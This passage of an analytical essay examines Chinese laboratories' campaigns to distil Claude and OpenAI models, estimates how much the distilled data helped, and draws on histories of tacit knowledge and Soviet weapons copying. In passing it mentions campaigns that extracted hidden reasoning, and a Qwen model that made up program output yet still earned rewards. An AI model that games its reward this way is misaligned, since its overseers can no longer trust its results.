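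On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The attempts began in early July and peaked on 24 and 25 July with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI linked a core group to Moonshot but wasn't sure that everyone involved belonged to one operation. It did not say how many requests succeeded. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot.

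Some of the evidence comes from outsiders. The Stack's *Stolen valor* reports on a paper by eight researchers from seven institutions. The paper suggested that Moonshot may have obtained hidden reasoning from American models, and it also implicated Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with cheaper Chinese models, so both have a commercial interest in these accusations. Anthropic also campaigns for export controls on chips, and many people took DeepSeek's success with few processors as a sign that the controls had failed. Anthropic replies that such advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but this defense of the controls works only if distillation contributed a lot. These interests are a good reason to want someone else to estimate the benefit of distillation, though they give little reason to doubt that the requests took place, since Anthropic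 can count them on its own servers.

### What China and the companies say

China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' accusations baseless on 9 September, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry said that distillation is a neutral technique used by companies everywhere, and that American developers had themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models. Much of its reply defends distillation rather than denying that it happened. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to "technological self-reliance". DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately answer AP's request for comment.

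Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model was a product of distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who saw no evidence for the American claims. Some of them pointed to technical innovations in the model.

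During the 2025 peer review of its *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its base model had trained on web pages, which include text written by other companies' models. DeepSeek's account doesn't conflict with Anthropic's figures, which concern a different teacher model and mostly a later period.

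### The size of the campaigns

DeepSeek trained the smaller models it distilled from R1 on about 800,000 samples, which is a useful benchmark for the size of these campaigns. The 16 million exchanges reported in February are 20 times that number, but DeepSeek's share was 150,000, less than a fifth of the benchmark.

| Laboratory | Period | Exchanges, by Anthropic's count | Multiple of the 800,000 samples |
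|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | 150,000 | 0.2 |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | 3.4 million | 4 |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | 13 million | 16 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April 2026 | 400,000 | 0.5 |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | 151 million | 189 |
| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | 23 million | 29 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days, June–July 2026 | 3.4 million | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | 12.1 million | 15 |

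In July, DeepSeek collected about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than the entire dataset used to train the models distilled from R1. The last five rows add up to about 190 million exchanges.

Comparing these counts with a pretraining corpus requires assuming how many tokens each exchange contains. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an Interconnects response to Anthropic's February post. The table adds a lower assumption and compares the totals with a corpus of ten trillion tokens, nearly twice the size of Olmo 3's.

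| Assumed tokens per exchange | 16 million exchanges | Share of the corpus | 190 million exchanges | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 billion | 0.16% | 190 billion | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | 160 billion | 1.6% | 1.9 trillion | 19% |
| 25,000 | 400 billion | 4% | 4.75 trillion | 48% |

The highest figures probably overstate how much new text the companies obtained. A program that uses Claude for a long coding task typically sends a separate request for each step, and each request includes a record of everything so far. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens. The requests and answers contain 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,275,000 tokens, an average of 25,500 per exchange, but only 50,000 of them are new. Counting the full exchanges would overstate the new text by a factor of about 25.

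The companies also didn't train on every exchange. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but Anthropic doesn't say what share. Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up text it had already collected.

However, such data matters more for fine-tuning than for pretraining. The supervised fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks making such a set ten times larger would be very reasonable. Even at 1,000 tokens per exchange, the February total nearly equals the Olmo 3 set and the September total is more than nine times as large. If the companies kept much of what they collected, they had enough to fill most of a large fine-tuning set.

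Small collections can matter too. The 16,000 requests that OpenAI counted at the July peak are only 2% of 800,000, but 16 times the number of examples used to train s1.

### Estimates of the benefit

Lambert thought in February that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model, and guessed that a small team was behind them. He thought the data collected by Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve a model's later training. But he would not call distillation a crucial factor in these labs' post-training, and he doubted that anyone could easily express its effect as months gained on the frontier.

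He gives several reasons. The benefit of distillation varies greatly by skill, and is largest where a laboratory has no good training process of its own. Adding another model's answers to an existing training process is also a research problem, because they sometimes make the student model worse. The best models now also depend on reinforcement learning, in which the student generates its own attempts, so the copier still has to pay for most of the computation.

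The September figures weaken the first part of Lambert's assessment. At its July rate, DeepSeek would have made 150,000 exchanges in just over four hours, so its later use of Claude was not a small experiment, even if its early use was. His other reasons still hold at the larger scale. In Javaheri and colleagues' experiments, for example, distillation added only about one point to what three small Qwen models achieved with reinforcement learning alone.

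Wildeford and Bearman are much more worried about distillation and want the US government to impose sanctions for it. But they call the size of the transfer "unclear and disputed" and say that Chinese companies make genuine advances of their own. They worry partly that outsiders can't tell those advances from gains made through distillation. They compare the situation with the Cold War "missile gap", when American policymakers wrongly thought the Soviet Union was ahead, and warn that distillation could make China look more capable of independent progress than it is.

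Anthropic claims a larger benefit. It reports from its own research that distillation gives "significant uplift" in reasoning, coding and tool use, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese laboratories collected. It also claims that a distilled student model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities from exchanges that contain little about those subjects. OpenAI took the same possibility seriously in its study of cyber skills. Without scores from Anthropic, however, it is impossible to tell how large the uplift is.

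The scale and sophistication of the campaigns don't establish the agencies' conclusion that distillation is the core of the companies' development. A company may send a hundred million requests because each one helps a lot, or because each one is cheap and helps a little. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, since it leaves out the cost of distilled data. If they mean what DeepSeek would have paid for the answers, the correction is probably small, since 20 billion tokens would cost $100,000 at RAND's upper limit of half a cent per thousand tokens. If they mean the research that went into making the teachers, the correction is enormous, but no developer includes earlier research by others in the cost of a training run.

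Labs have also used Claude for more than answers to copy. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used it to develop software for reinforcement learning and to do research on model architecture. Zhipu used it to write tasks, filter training data and grade other models' outputs. A grade may be only a few tokens long, but it can determine whether a long answer goes into the training set. Part of Lambert's objection about reinforcement learning doesn't apply to tasks and grades, because the student model can make its own attempts at problems Claude wrote. Token counts can therefore understate the benefit as well as overstate it.

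People also disagree about whether a distilled model can surpass the model it learned from. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said that Chinese laboratories distil American models and "can never get ahead of us", according to AP. Lambert's counterexample to this kind of argument is Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet, which was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, in his view largely because Anthropic had distilled it so well. Some student models in the experiments by Busbridge and colleagues also outperformed their teachers. A company that depends entirely on a rival's latest model would find it hard to overtake that rival, but one that adds its own reinforcement learning could.

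### Tests the companies could not prepare for

Independent tests give some evidence that the accused companies' models resemble American ones in more than style. A model that had learned only its teacher's style should do badly on unfamiliar problems, but the UK's AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models on the institute's own cyber tasks, including long simulated attacks.

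The models seem to fall further behind when their makers can't see the questions in advance. The comparison of public and private benchmarks mentioned earlier found that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Heavy distillation aimed at familiar tests could produce this pattern, but so could ordinary training on similar questions. Lambert says that Chinese laboratories look closer to the frontier than they are because they approach benchmarks differently.

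Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, allows a rough check on one campaign. Anthropic says that before releasing it, Zhipu set out to collect cyber skills from another American laboratory's best model, with Claude Opus 4.6 grading many of the answers. If this had helped a great deal, GLM-5.3 should have been clearly closer to the frontier than GLM-5.2. It was six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index, no closer than AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2. This is evidence against a dramatic benefit, but the campaign may still have been useful, because the two tests differ and GLM-5.3 might have been further behind without it.

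### Why the causes are hard to separate

A laboratory that collects Claude's answers is usually improving its model in many other ways at the same time. Lambert judges from Chinese laboratories' published research that they have excellent systems for reinforcement learning. These laboratories can also read DeepSeek's paper on R1 and the complete recipe for Olmo 3, and learn from open-weight models that anyone may use. If Kimi K3 is better at programming than its predecessor, any of these could be the cause.

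The effects of computing power and distillation are particularly hard to separate. A laboratory with enough processors can run models itself to generate training data, as the Olmo 3 team did on a supercomputer, while one with too few can buy answers from a commercial model. Lambert therefore describes access to such a model as a way of getting more computation. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. Both are probably right, since buying answers saves some computation but the laboratory still has to train a model on them.

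Text from American models also reaches Chinese ones without any distillation campaign, because people post chatbots' answers on websites that are later collected for pretraining. A Chinese model that calls itself Claude, or writes in Claude's style, may have picked this up from the web. Even if a rival's model repeated a phrase that a developer had planted in its own model's answers, this would show only that the phrase had reached the rival's training data, possibly after somebody published it. It wouldn't show how much the surrounding data improved the rival's model.

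Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*. The peak that OpenAI observed came more than a week later, so requests made then can't have contributed to the original K3, though they could have helped a later version. The agencies say that Moonshot also trained K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic published its safety report on Fable 5 on 9 June, about five weeks before K3's release. That is enough time for fine-tuning, since everything after pretraining took the Olmo 3 team about nine days for a much smaller model. But Fable 5 is very unlikely to have shaped much of K3's pretraining.

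### Data that would settle it

The companies themselves could measure the benefit by training the same base model with and without the distilled data. They would have to decide what goes in its place, because the answer depends on that choice. Suppose a company trains three copies and scores them on Epoch's index:

| Training data after pretraining | Score |
|---|---|
| The company's own data | 144 |
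| Its own data and answers from an open-weight model | 148 |
| Its own data and answers from Claude | 150 |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, training on Claude's answers raises the company's score six points above what it would get from its own data alone, but only two points above what it would get from answers available legally and for free. The best score rises by 14 points a year, so the first gain is worth about five months of progress and the second less than two. Two people who accept the same results could therefore disagree about whether distillation is essential or merely convenient.

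To check such a test, outsiders would need records of where each part of the training data came from and versions of the model saved before and after each training stage. The accused companies are unlikely to publish these. Anthropic can't supply them either, because it sees the requests but not the training runs. However, Alibaba's requests for help with its training software may have revealed something about what the data was for.

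The accusers could publish more of their data, especially the dates and subjects of the requests. Anthropic knows that MiniMax concentrated on agentic coding and the use of tools. If MiniMax's next model gained 12 points on new tests of those skills and 5 points on skills MiniMax had not asked about, distillation might explain as much as the full 7-point difference. It would probably explain less, because a company is likely to collect data on the skills it is already working hardest to improve.

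Another approach is to watch what happens when companies lose access. OpenAI says it had stopped the campaign against its models by 28 July. If distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, those that lose access should fall behind ByteDance, provided ByteDance really doesn't distil its rivals' models. Comparing Chinese companies with one another is better than watching the gap between China and the United States, because Washington is also restricting chips, which could widen that gap too.

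## Which know-how is tacit, and how can one tell?

When a rival steals a company's model weights or trains on its model's answers, the company's staff still know things that no file contains. This know-how protects the company more if the staff can't put it into words, because a thief could then have every document and still struggle to build the next model. If they simply never wrote it down, a rival might learn it in an afternoon by hiring one of them.

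The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, summing it up as "we can know more than we can tell." Most cyclists can't explain how they keep their balance, and children learn to ride by trying rather than by reading instructions. Tacit knowledge differs from a secret recipe, which any competent person who steals it can use, because it may be missing even from documents that the makers hand over willingly. One way to tell whether know-how is tacit or merely secret is to give competent people everything the makers have written down, keep them away from the makers, and see whether they succeed.

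### A laser that nobody could build from the journals

The sociologist Harry Collins found a case close to this test in *The TEA Set* (1974), which followed attempts to copy a new gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in early 1968 and announced it in 1970. The laser cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days.

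In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed their staff, and later people at five North American laboratories. Several groups had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but nobody he spoke to had succeeded that way. The successful builders had all been in contact with a laboratory that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff who moved. Collins diagrammed twelve links through which the know-how had spread, four of which involved someone moving for a long period.

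The written accounts fell short for several different reasons.

| Why the account left something out | Example | What could pass it on |
|---|---|---|
| The makers kept it back | Scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing | A recruit, or knowing what to ask |
| The reader couldn't tell that it mattered | Builders working from a circuit diagram put a heavy part on the bench, which made one wire too long for the laser to work | Seeing a working laser |
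| The makers didn't know that it mattered | One laser depended on a property of its transformer that people then thought insignificant | An experienced visitor, or an exact copy |
| Nobody could put it into words | Skills that come only with practice, like balancing on a bicycle | Practice, ideally beside an expert |

The wire example comes from Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. Collins later separated know-how that people could write down but don't from know-how that nobody can write down. Much of the trouble with the laser involved the first kind. Once somebody had noticed that the wire had to be short, they could have written that in one line.

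Builders also needed to know what didn't matter. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A group that tried to follow the equations found the machining impossibly difficult. Another British group had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins thought that sharing this information could have saved about six months and £2,000.

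The study has some weaknesses as a test. The laboratories were competing with each other, so it is often hard to tell how much secrecy contributed to a failure. The lasers were also unreliable even for people who knew how to build them. One scientist said large ones might work one day in five. The literature also improved, and a later article included scale drawings and part numbers, although an American group that set out to follow it still began by phoning its authors.

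In a second case, Western researchers took until the summer of 1999 to repeat measurements that Russian physicists had made 20 years earlier. The measurements were of the "quality factor" of sapphire, which describes how slowly its vibrations die away. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge. The crystal hung from a fine thread, and a translated Russian paper mentioned that the thread had a fatty film on it. According to an editorial in Nature, Western researchers tried various lubricants for years before they realised that one of the Russians sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The paper could have explained this in a sentence too, although finding the right amount of grease and the right person to supply it would still have taken some practice.

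### Can a country forget how to make a weapon?

Know-how that exists only in people can be lost when they die. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if all design and production of nuclear weapons stopped for about two generations, the tacit part of the knowledge might vanish. Anyone starting again would then have to reinvent a good deal, even with the surviving documents and old weapons.

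Some of their evidence comes from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, where many physicists expected the work to be easy once they had the nuclear material. The first plans were for 43 people, including secretaries, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), which reprints the article. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. This shows that the work required far more than knowing the physics, but it doesn't show that the missing engineering knowledge was tacit. Engineers may have found solutions to many of the problems that they could easily write down afterwards.

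MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories. The designers relied heavily on judgement and had learned from full-scale tests whether it was good. This evidence is more direct, though people whose careers depend on their judgement have some reason to rate it highly, and many of these designers were uneasy about a future without tests. Finally, other countries, including the Soviet Union and Britain, had to redo much of the work even when they started from an American design.

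The article lists three reasons not to exaggerate the conclusion. Anyone starting again would know from the earlier programmes roughly how hard the task was. They could get some of the skills from related industries. And there might be an easier way to make something crude that worked. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what else a country needs, including materials, money and institutions that can manage a huge construction project. A country without these would fail even with the right experts.

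Experience since the United States stopped full-scale tests in 1992 supports both sides. The laboratories have recruited and trained a new generation with the help of supercomputers and smaller experiments, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test*. Yet their senior managers still say that confidence in the weapons ultimately rests on expert judgement. The know-how has survived so far because the laboratories kept working and teaching, whereas MacKenzie and Spinardi predicted what would happen if they stopped.

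### Fogbank

The United States stopped making Fogbank, a classified material used in some American warheads, and had trouble starting again. The government ended production in the early 1990s and dismantled the production facility, leaving only a small pilot plant, but by 2000 it needed more Fogbank to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office, found that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had left.

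The NNSA knew about the problem and planned for two years of practice in a new plant. But the plant opened about a year late, and in March 2007 the agency found problems with the final batches of Fogbank. The first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year behind schedule. GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million, of which $22 million went on fixing Fogbank production, $23 million on developing a substitute, and $24 million on keeping an assembly plant ready during the delay.

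In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA said it had never lost the recipe, but admitted that the departure of experienced staff had made the work harder. The Center argued that GAO's findings showed terrible management rather than a lack of expertise. The delays give this argument some support, since the warhead was late by almost exactly as long as the plant had been.

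Everyone in this argument had an interest. The agency wanted to look competent, and Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* points out that some people had used the loss of Fogbank to argue for new warheads. But the dates suggest that the agency could relearn the process, though slowly for something it had made before. The new plant opened in about the spring of 2006, and the NNSA said it had been producing good Fogbank since the spring of 2008. Relearning therefore took roughly the two years that the agency had originally allowed, on top of earlier work at the pilot plant.

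Better records would have helped only with things the original staff knew. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a later Los Alamos article, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, traces the problem to a single feature of the material. If the original staff never realised that this feature mattered, they could not have recorded its importance, and interviewing them before they retired might not have helped either.

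### Which parts of AI development are tacit?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest six properties to consider when protecting an algorithmic insight. Four affect how easily it leaks: its size, how many people need access to it, the medium that holds it, and whether outsiders can observe it. The other two affect its value to a thief: how well it transfers to other models and hardware, and how long it stays useful before someone improves on it or discovers it independently.

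The table applies these properties to four kinds of know-how that may be missing from a stolen recipe. The entries are estimates, since nobody has measured them.

| Know-how | Size | Access | Medium | Observable from outside? | Transferable? | Shelf life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging training data | Many small decisions | Data teams | Filtering code, labelled examples, people's eye for bad text | Hardly | Mostly | Long |
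| Working out why a training run is failing | Large | A few experienced engineers | Logs, messages, memory | No | Partly, since new hardware fails in new ways | Medium |
| Designing reinforcement-learning tasks | Large | Several teams | Code, plus a sense of how models cheat | Partly | Mostly | Short for the tasks, longer for the skill |
| Knowing what did not work | Small for each item | Whoever tried it | Experiment records, memory | No | Uncertain, since a method can fail in a small model and work in a large one | Short |

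Working out why a training run is failing is probably the know-how most like building the laser. When a model's loss suddenly rises, the cause could be a bad batch of text, a learning rate that is too high, or a faulty processor, and the graph may look much the same in each case. An engineer who has seen this dozens of times knows what to check first. The engineer could write some of that experience down as a checklist, but might not notice everything that goes into the decision.

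Reinforcement-learning tasks and the software that scores them are files, so they are easier to copy than the ability to foresee how a model will earn the reward without learning the skill. For example, the Qwen model that wrote programs and then made up their output still earned rewards, because its answers were often right. A thief who has last year's tasks can train on them immediately, but may not know how to prevent the next model from finding new shortcuts.

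Knowledge of failures is hardly tacit, even though people often don't record it. Suppose a team has 20 methods that look equally promising, only one works, and each takes a month to try. Trying them in random order would take 10.5 months on average. A recruit who knows that 15 of them fail could list those on a single page, which would leave the team five to try and cut the average to three months.

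The most valuable know-how may not be tacit. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Their example is the transformer's attention mechanism, which is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. A competent listener could then implement it with some engineering, without an apprenticeship.

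### Why AI might be easier to copy than a laser

Many of the details that made the laser builders fail were physical, such as the length of a wire. A copy of a training program, by contrast, includes every setting, even those its programmers never realized were important. A thief with the complete code and data, and similar processors, could probably repeat a training run without understanding it well.

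This advantage shrinks as soon as the thief changes something. A setting that works on one kind of chip may fail on another, and one that suits a small model may not suit a model ten times larger. The thief then needs to know why the original team chose the setting. Missing know-how is therefore likely to cause more trouble for someone building a successor than for someone reproducing the original.

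Computing power can also replace some judgement, as when the Olmo 3 team tried four learning rates at once instead of predicting the best one. And machine learning can copy judgement that people can't explain. An expert who can't say why one web page is better than another can still label 10,000 pages as good or bad. A small model trained on those labels will reproduce much of the expert's taste, and anyone can copy its weights.

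Knowing that something is possible also helps. The Canadian team built its laser despite assurances that the principle could not work. Once it had succeeded, others could start with much more confidence. Laboratories can also catch up independently, without any leak. Collins notes that a British and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version of the laser, although neither seems to have thought of the simpler one.

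In AI, the best-known example is the reasoning model. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The release showed that a model could do much better on hard problems by reasoning at length, but it didn't show how to train one. DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model on 20 November, 69 days later. DeepSeek's paper on R1 followed on 22 January 2025, 132 days after o1-preview.

These intervals are only rough evidence about rediscovery. DeepSeek may have started before September, in which case the work took longer than 132 days. If DeepSeek did distil OpenAI's models, which it denies, the work was not fully independent. The interval also starts when OpenAI released its model, not when it discovered the method. Still, whatever tacit knowledge OpenAI's researchers had about training reasoning models did not hold off a capable competitor for long. Without the paper, a weaker laboratory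 might have needed years.

### People who change employers

Collins's study suggests that hiring someone is one of the best ways to get know-how that isn't in the documents. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human spying and weaknesses in how companies manage their staff as highly feasible ways to obtain insights, even for the least capable attackers. But there were only 20 experts, and they judged how easily insights could leak, not how much a rival would gain.

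Mistral is an example of what experienced staff can do legally. Two of its three founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, had worked on LLaMA at Meta, and the third, Arthur Mensch, came from Google DeepMind. They founded the company in April 2023 and released their first model, with 7 billion weights, that September. A team of beginners seems very unlikely to have managed this in five months. But Meta had published a paper on LLaMA, and talented people with plenty of money might have moved quickly anyway, so it is hard to say how much of the speed came from unpublished know-how.

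The laser study is better evidence in one respect, because it includes groups that tried, failed, and then made further visits and calls. The equivalent in AI would be a laboratory that could not get a published method to work until it hired someone who had used the method. Companies have little reason to publish such cases. Without them, it is easy to overestimate a recruit's value, because successful laboratories tend to hire experienced people and also have more processors.

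Some of the know-how is also spread across groups. One engineer may know how to prepare the data and another how to keep thousands of processors running, but neither can do the other's job. A rival that hires one of them gets a good engineer and perhaps a list of failed experiments, but might have to hire several people to get the whole process working.

### Can a stolen model be the expert?

Until recently, a thief who lacked expertise had to find a person who had it. A model that can do AI research might change this. It could diagnose a failing training run without explaining how, just as a cyclist can ride without explaining how to balance. The thief could use the skill without turning it into written instructions.

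The training of such a model determines how much of the owner's know-how it contains. A model trained only on published papers and code would contain only knowledge available to any well-read outsider, though it might apply that knowledge faster. If the company also trained it on its own engineers' work, with rewards for finding the right fault or choosing the right experiment, the weights could contain some of the judgement that the company never documented. They would not contain the results of experiments done after the training.

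A company's figures for how much of its research a model does would be a poor guide to what a thief would gain, because the thief may lack the company's code, experiment records, processors and staff. A model that does a quarter of the work inside the company might do much less for a group that can't do the rest.

The thief could test the model on training runs whose faults are already known. If it finds the faults more often than the thief's own engineers do, it has know-how they lack. A harder test would be a decision that takes months to prove right or wrong, such as which data to use for a much larger model.

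## What did the copying of foreign weapons show?

Between 1945 and 1960 the Soviet Union copied an American bomber, atomic bomb and missile. Its engineers had complete aircraft to work from for the bomber, spies' reports for the atomic bomb, and one small specimen for the missile. Unlike Collins's successful laser builders, who had all been in contact with a working laboratory, they could not visit the American factories or phone the designers. These cases therefore give some idea of how far a capable copier can get from a leak alone.

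### The Tu-4 bomber

The Boeing B-29 was the most advanced bomber of the Second World War. Its crew sat in pressurised compartments and fired most of its guns by remote control. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009), by the aviation historian Walter Boyne, the programme cost about $3 billion, more than the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. The Soviet Union asked the United States, its ally, for 120 B-29s and got none.

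In 1944, three B-29s in trouble landed near Vladivostok, and a fourth crashed nearby. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews and later let them escape through Iran, but it kept the aircraft. Soviet pilots tested them from January to July 1945. The designer Andrei Tupolev was already working on his own bomber, which was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment. In June 1945, Stalin ordered him to copy the B-29 within two years.

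The Soviet air force could already fly the three interned B-29s and learn what they could do, and it used one for test work for almost a decade. But three bombers were too few for a strategic air force, and building more took far more work than copying an AI model's file.

Tupolev's team took one aircraft apart in the reverse of Boeing's assembly order. It kept a second as a reference and the third for flying, and took spare parts from the wreck. The team measured, weighed, photographed and described every piece, and worked out what it was made of. CBS News' *Piece By Piece*, which reports on 12 years of research by the Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum, counts about 105,000 parts, 40,000 drawings, and 900 factories and research institutes. Mike's Research (2023) gives 105,000 as the number of drawings, probably by confusing it with the number of parts.

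Stalin wanted every detail copied exactly. This made engineering sense, because a change to one part can force changes to the parts around it. Tupolev also had a personal reason to avoid changes. He had spent years as a prisoner, and he knew that Lavrenti Beria, the chief of the secret police, might treat any change as treason. Exact copying also helped because nobody needed to know why Boeing had chosen a particular dimension.

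But an exact copy was impossible. Much of the B-29's aluminium skin was a sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 millimetres) thick, and Soviet mills made sheet only in metric sizes. A 1.8-millimetre sheet would have been 13% heavier, while a thinner one might have been too weak. The engineers therefore had to rediscover some of Boeing's reasons, working out how strong each aluminium part needed to be before choosing a slightly thicker or thinner sheet. They kept the aircraft within 1% of its intended weight.

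Accounts differ about the other measurements. Boyne writes that the drawings converted American units to metric, but according to the blog Bayou Renaissance Man (2014), Tupolev decided early on not to convert them because it would take too long. Boyne, a former director of the National Air and Space Museum, is the better source.

| Part of the B-29 | Difficulty for Soviet industry | What it did |
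|---|---|---|
| Aluminium skin | No sheet in American thicknesses | Recalculated the strength of each part |
| Plastics, synthetic fabrics, lubricants | Little experience of making them | Analysed samples and developed equivalents |
| Remote-controlled guns | Unfamiliar computers, switches and small parts | Copied the system but fitted Soviet cannon |
| Engines | Complicated and unreliable even in the original | Used a Soviet engine of similar power |
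| Radio | A newer American set was available | Copied the newer set, from another aircraft |

The engine shows how much a copier's earlier experience matters. Soviet factories had built American Wright engines under licence for years, and Ingenium's *An American in Moscow* notes that the cylinders of the Tu-4's engine resembled those of a licensed Wright design. So before the war, Soviet engineers had already largely learned to make one of the hardest parts of the B-29.

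The first Tu-4 flew on 19 May 1947, 23 months after Stalin's order. Three Tu-4s appeared at a Moscow air show that August. Western observers hoped that these were the three interned B-29s, until an airliner based on the same design flew past. Soviet factories built about 850 Tu-4s before production ended in 1952.

The copy was close enough to share many of the original's problems. CBS News lists engine fires among the faults that Soviet engineers copied, though this can't be quite right, because the engine was a Soviet design. That engine seems to have caught fire for similar reasons.

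The B-29 first flew in September 1942, four years and eight months before the Tu-4, which entered large-scale service only in 1949. The Soviet air force began replacing the Tu-4 with a jet bomber in 1954. The Tu-4 could have reached Chicago or Los Angeles only by flying one way. Even so, the ageing copy was very useful to a country that had nothing better. A Tu-4 dropped a Soviet atomic bomb in a test in October 1951, and Von Hardesty, who led the Smithsonian's research, writes that the Tu-4 and its jet successors prompted the United States to build new air defences.

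Boyne thinks the copying mattered most because it forced Soviet industry to learn to mass-produce new materials, electronics and instruments. The space programme later used Tupolev's way of coordinating hundreds of suppliers. The aircraft itself led to less. Tupolev's bureau enlarged the design into the Tu-85, which was over 50% heavier and had nearly twice the range, but built only two before the government chose a faster turboprop bomber.

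Boyne also claims that without the Tu-4, the Soviet Union could not have delivered nuclear weapons for many years. This is plausible but hard to check, because Tupolev put aside his own bomber to make the copy, and nobody knows when that bomber would have been ready if 900 factories had worked on it.

### The first Soviet atomic bomb

Soviet scientists had reports about the atomic bomb but no specimen, and at first their government hardly used the reports. In the autumn of 1941 a spy in London passed on a British study which concluded that a bomb was feasible. The historian David Holloway, in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview*, says the government did nothing about it because the German army was advancing on Moscow and Beria suspected that material this good was a trap. Stalin did not set up a research project until September 1942. It was small, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov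 soon took charge of it.

The most valuable reports came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who went to the Los Alamos laboratory with a British team in 1944. He supplied measurements of plutonium that Soviet physicists could not make themselves because they had no plutonium. In June 1945 he sent a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Moscow Times (2019) reports that two historians had identified another spy at Los Alamos, Oscar Seborer, after 70 years. They were still waiting for documents that would show what he had worked on there, so the list of what leaked is still incomplete.

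Some of the help was public, including the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that the American government published in 1945. The destruction of Hiroshima also proved that a bomb would work, which changed Soviet priorities more than any secret report had. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria had asked for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the country's first priority.

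Soviet scientists could not simply follow the American description. According to a 1995 review by the physicist Rudolf Peierls in The New York Review of Books, Yulii Khariton, who was in charge of designing the bomb, and his colleagues had to check everything because they couldn't be sure that Fuchs was reliable. Kurchatov was not allowed to tell most of his scientists about the spying, so he suggested promising lines of research in meetings and they did the work themselves. Some assumed that another Soviet group had already solved the same problem, and Kurchatov gained a reputation for remarkable intuition.

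Redoing the calculations must have used up some of the time the spies had saved. It probably also helped, because a scientist who has redone a calculation is better able to change the design later than one who has only read the answer.

Soviet physicists had to be good to use the intelligence they received. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of Holloway's book, quotes his view that they could use it well because they were already so advanced. They had worked on nuclear chain reactions from 1939 until the German invasion. Peierls rated them lower, writing that Soviet nuclear physics "was not very strong" before the war and had trouble keeping up with discoveries in the West. But both men describe physicists who could read the reports critically and use them.

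### What the spies could not send

In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. A Soviet team sent to Germany that May had found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a town. Khariton said that, according to Kurchatov, this oxide had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. In 1946 prospectors found large uranium deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany.

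Official figures for 1951 show how much of the project consisted of this kind of work:

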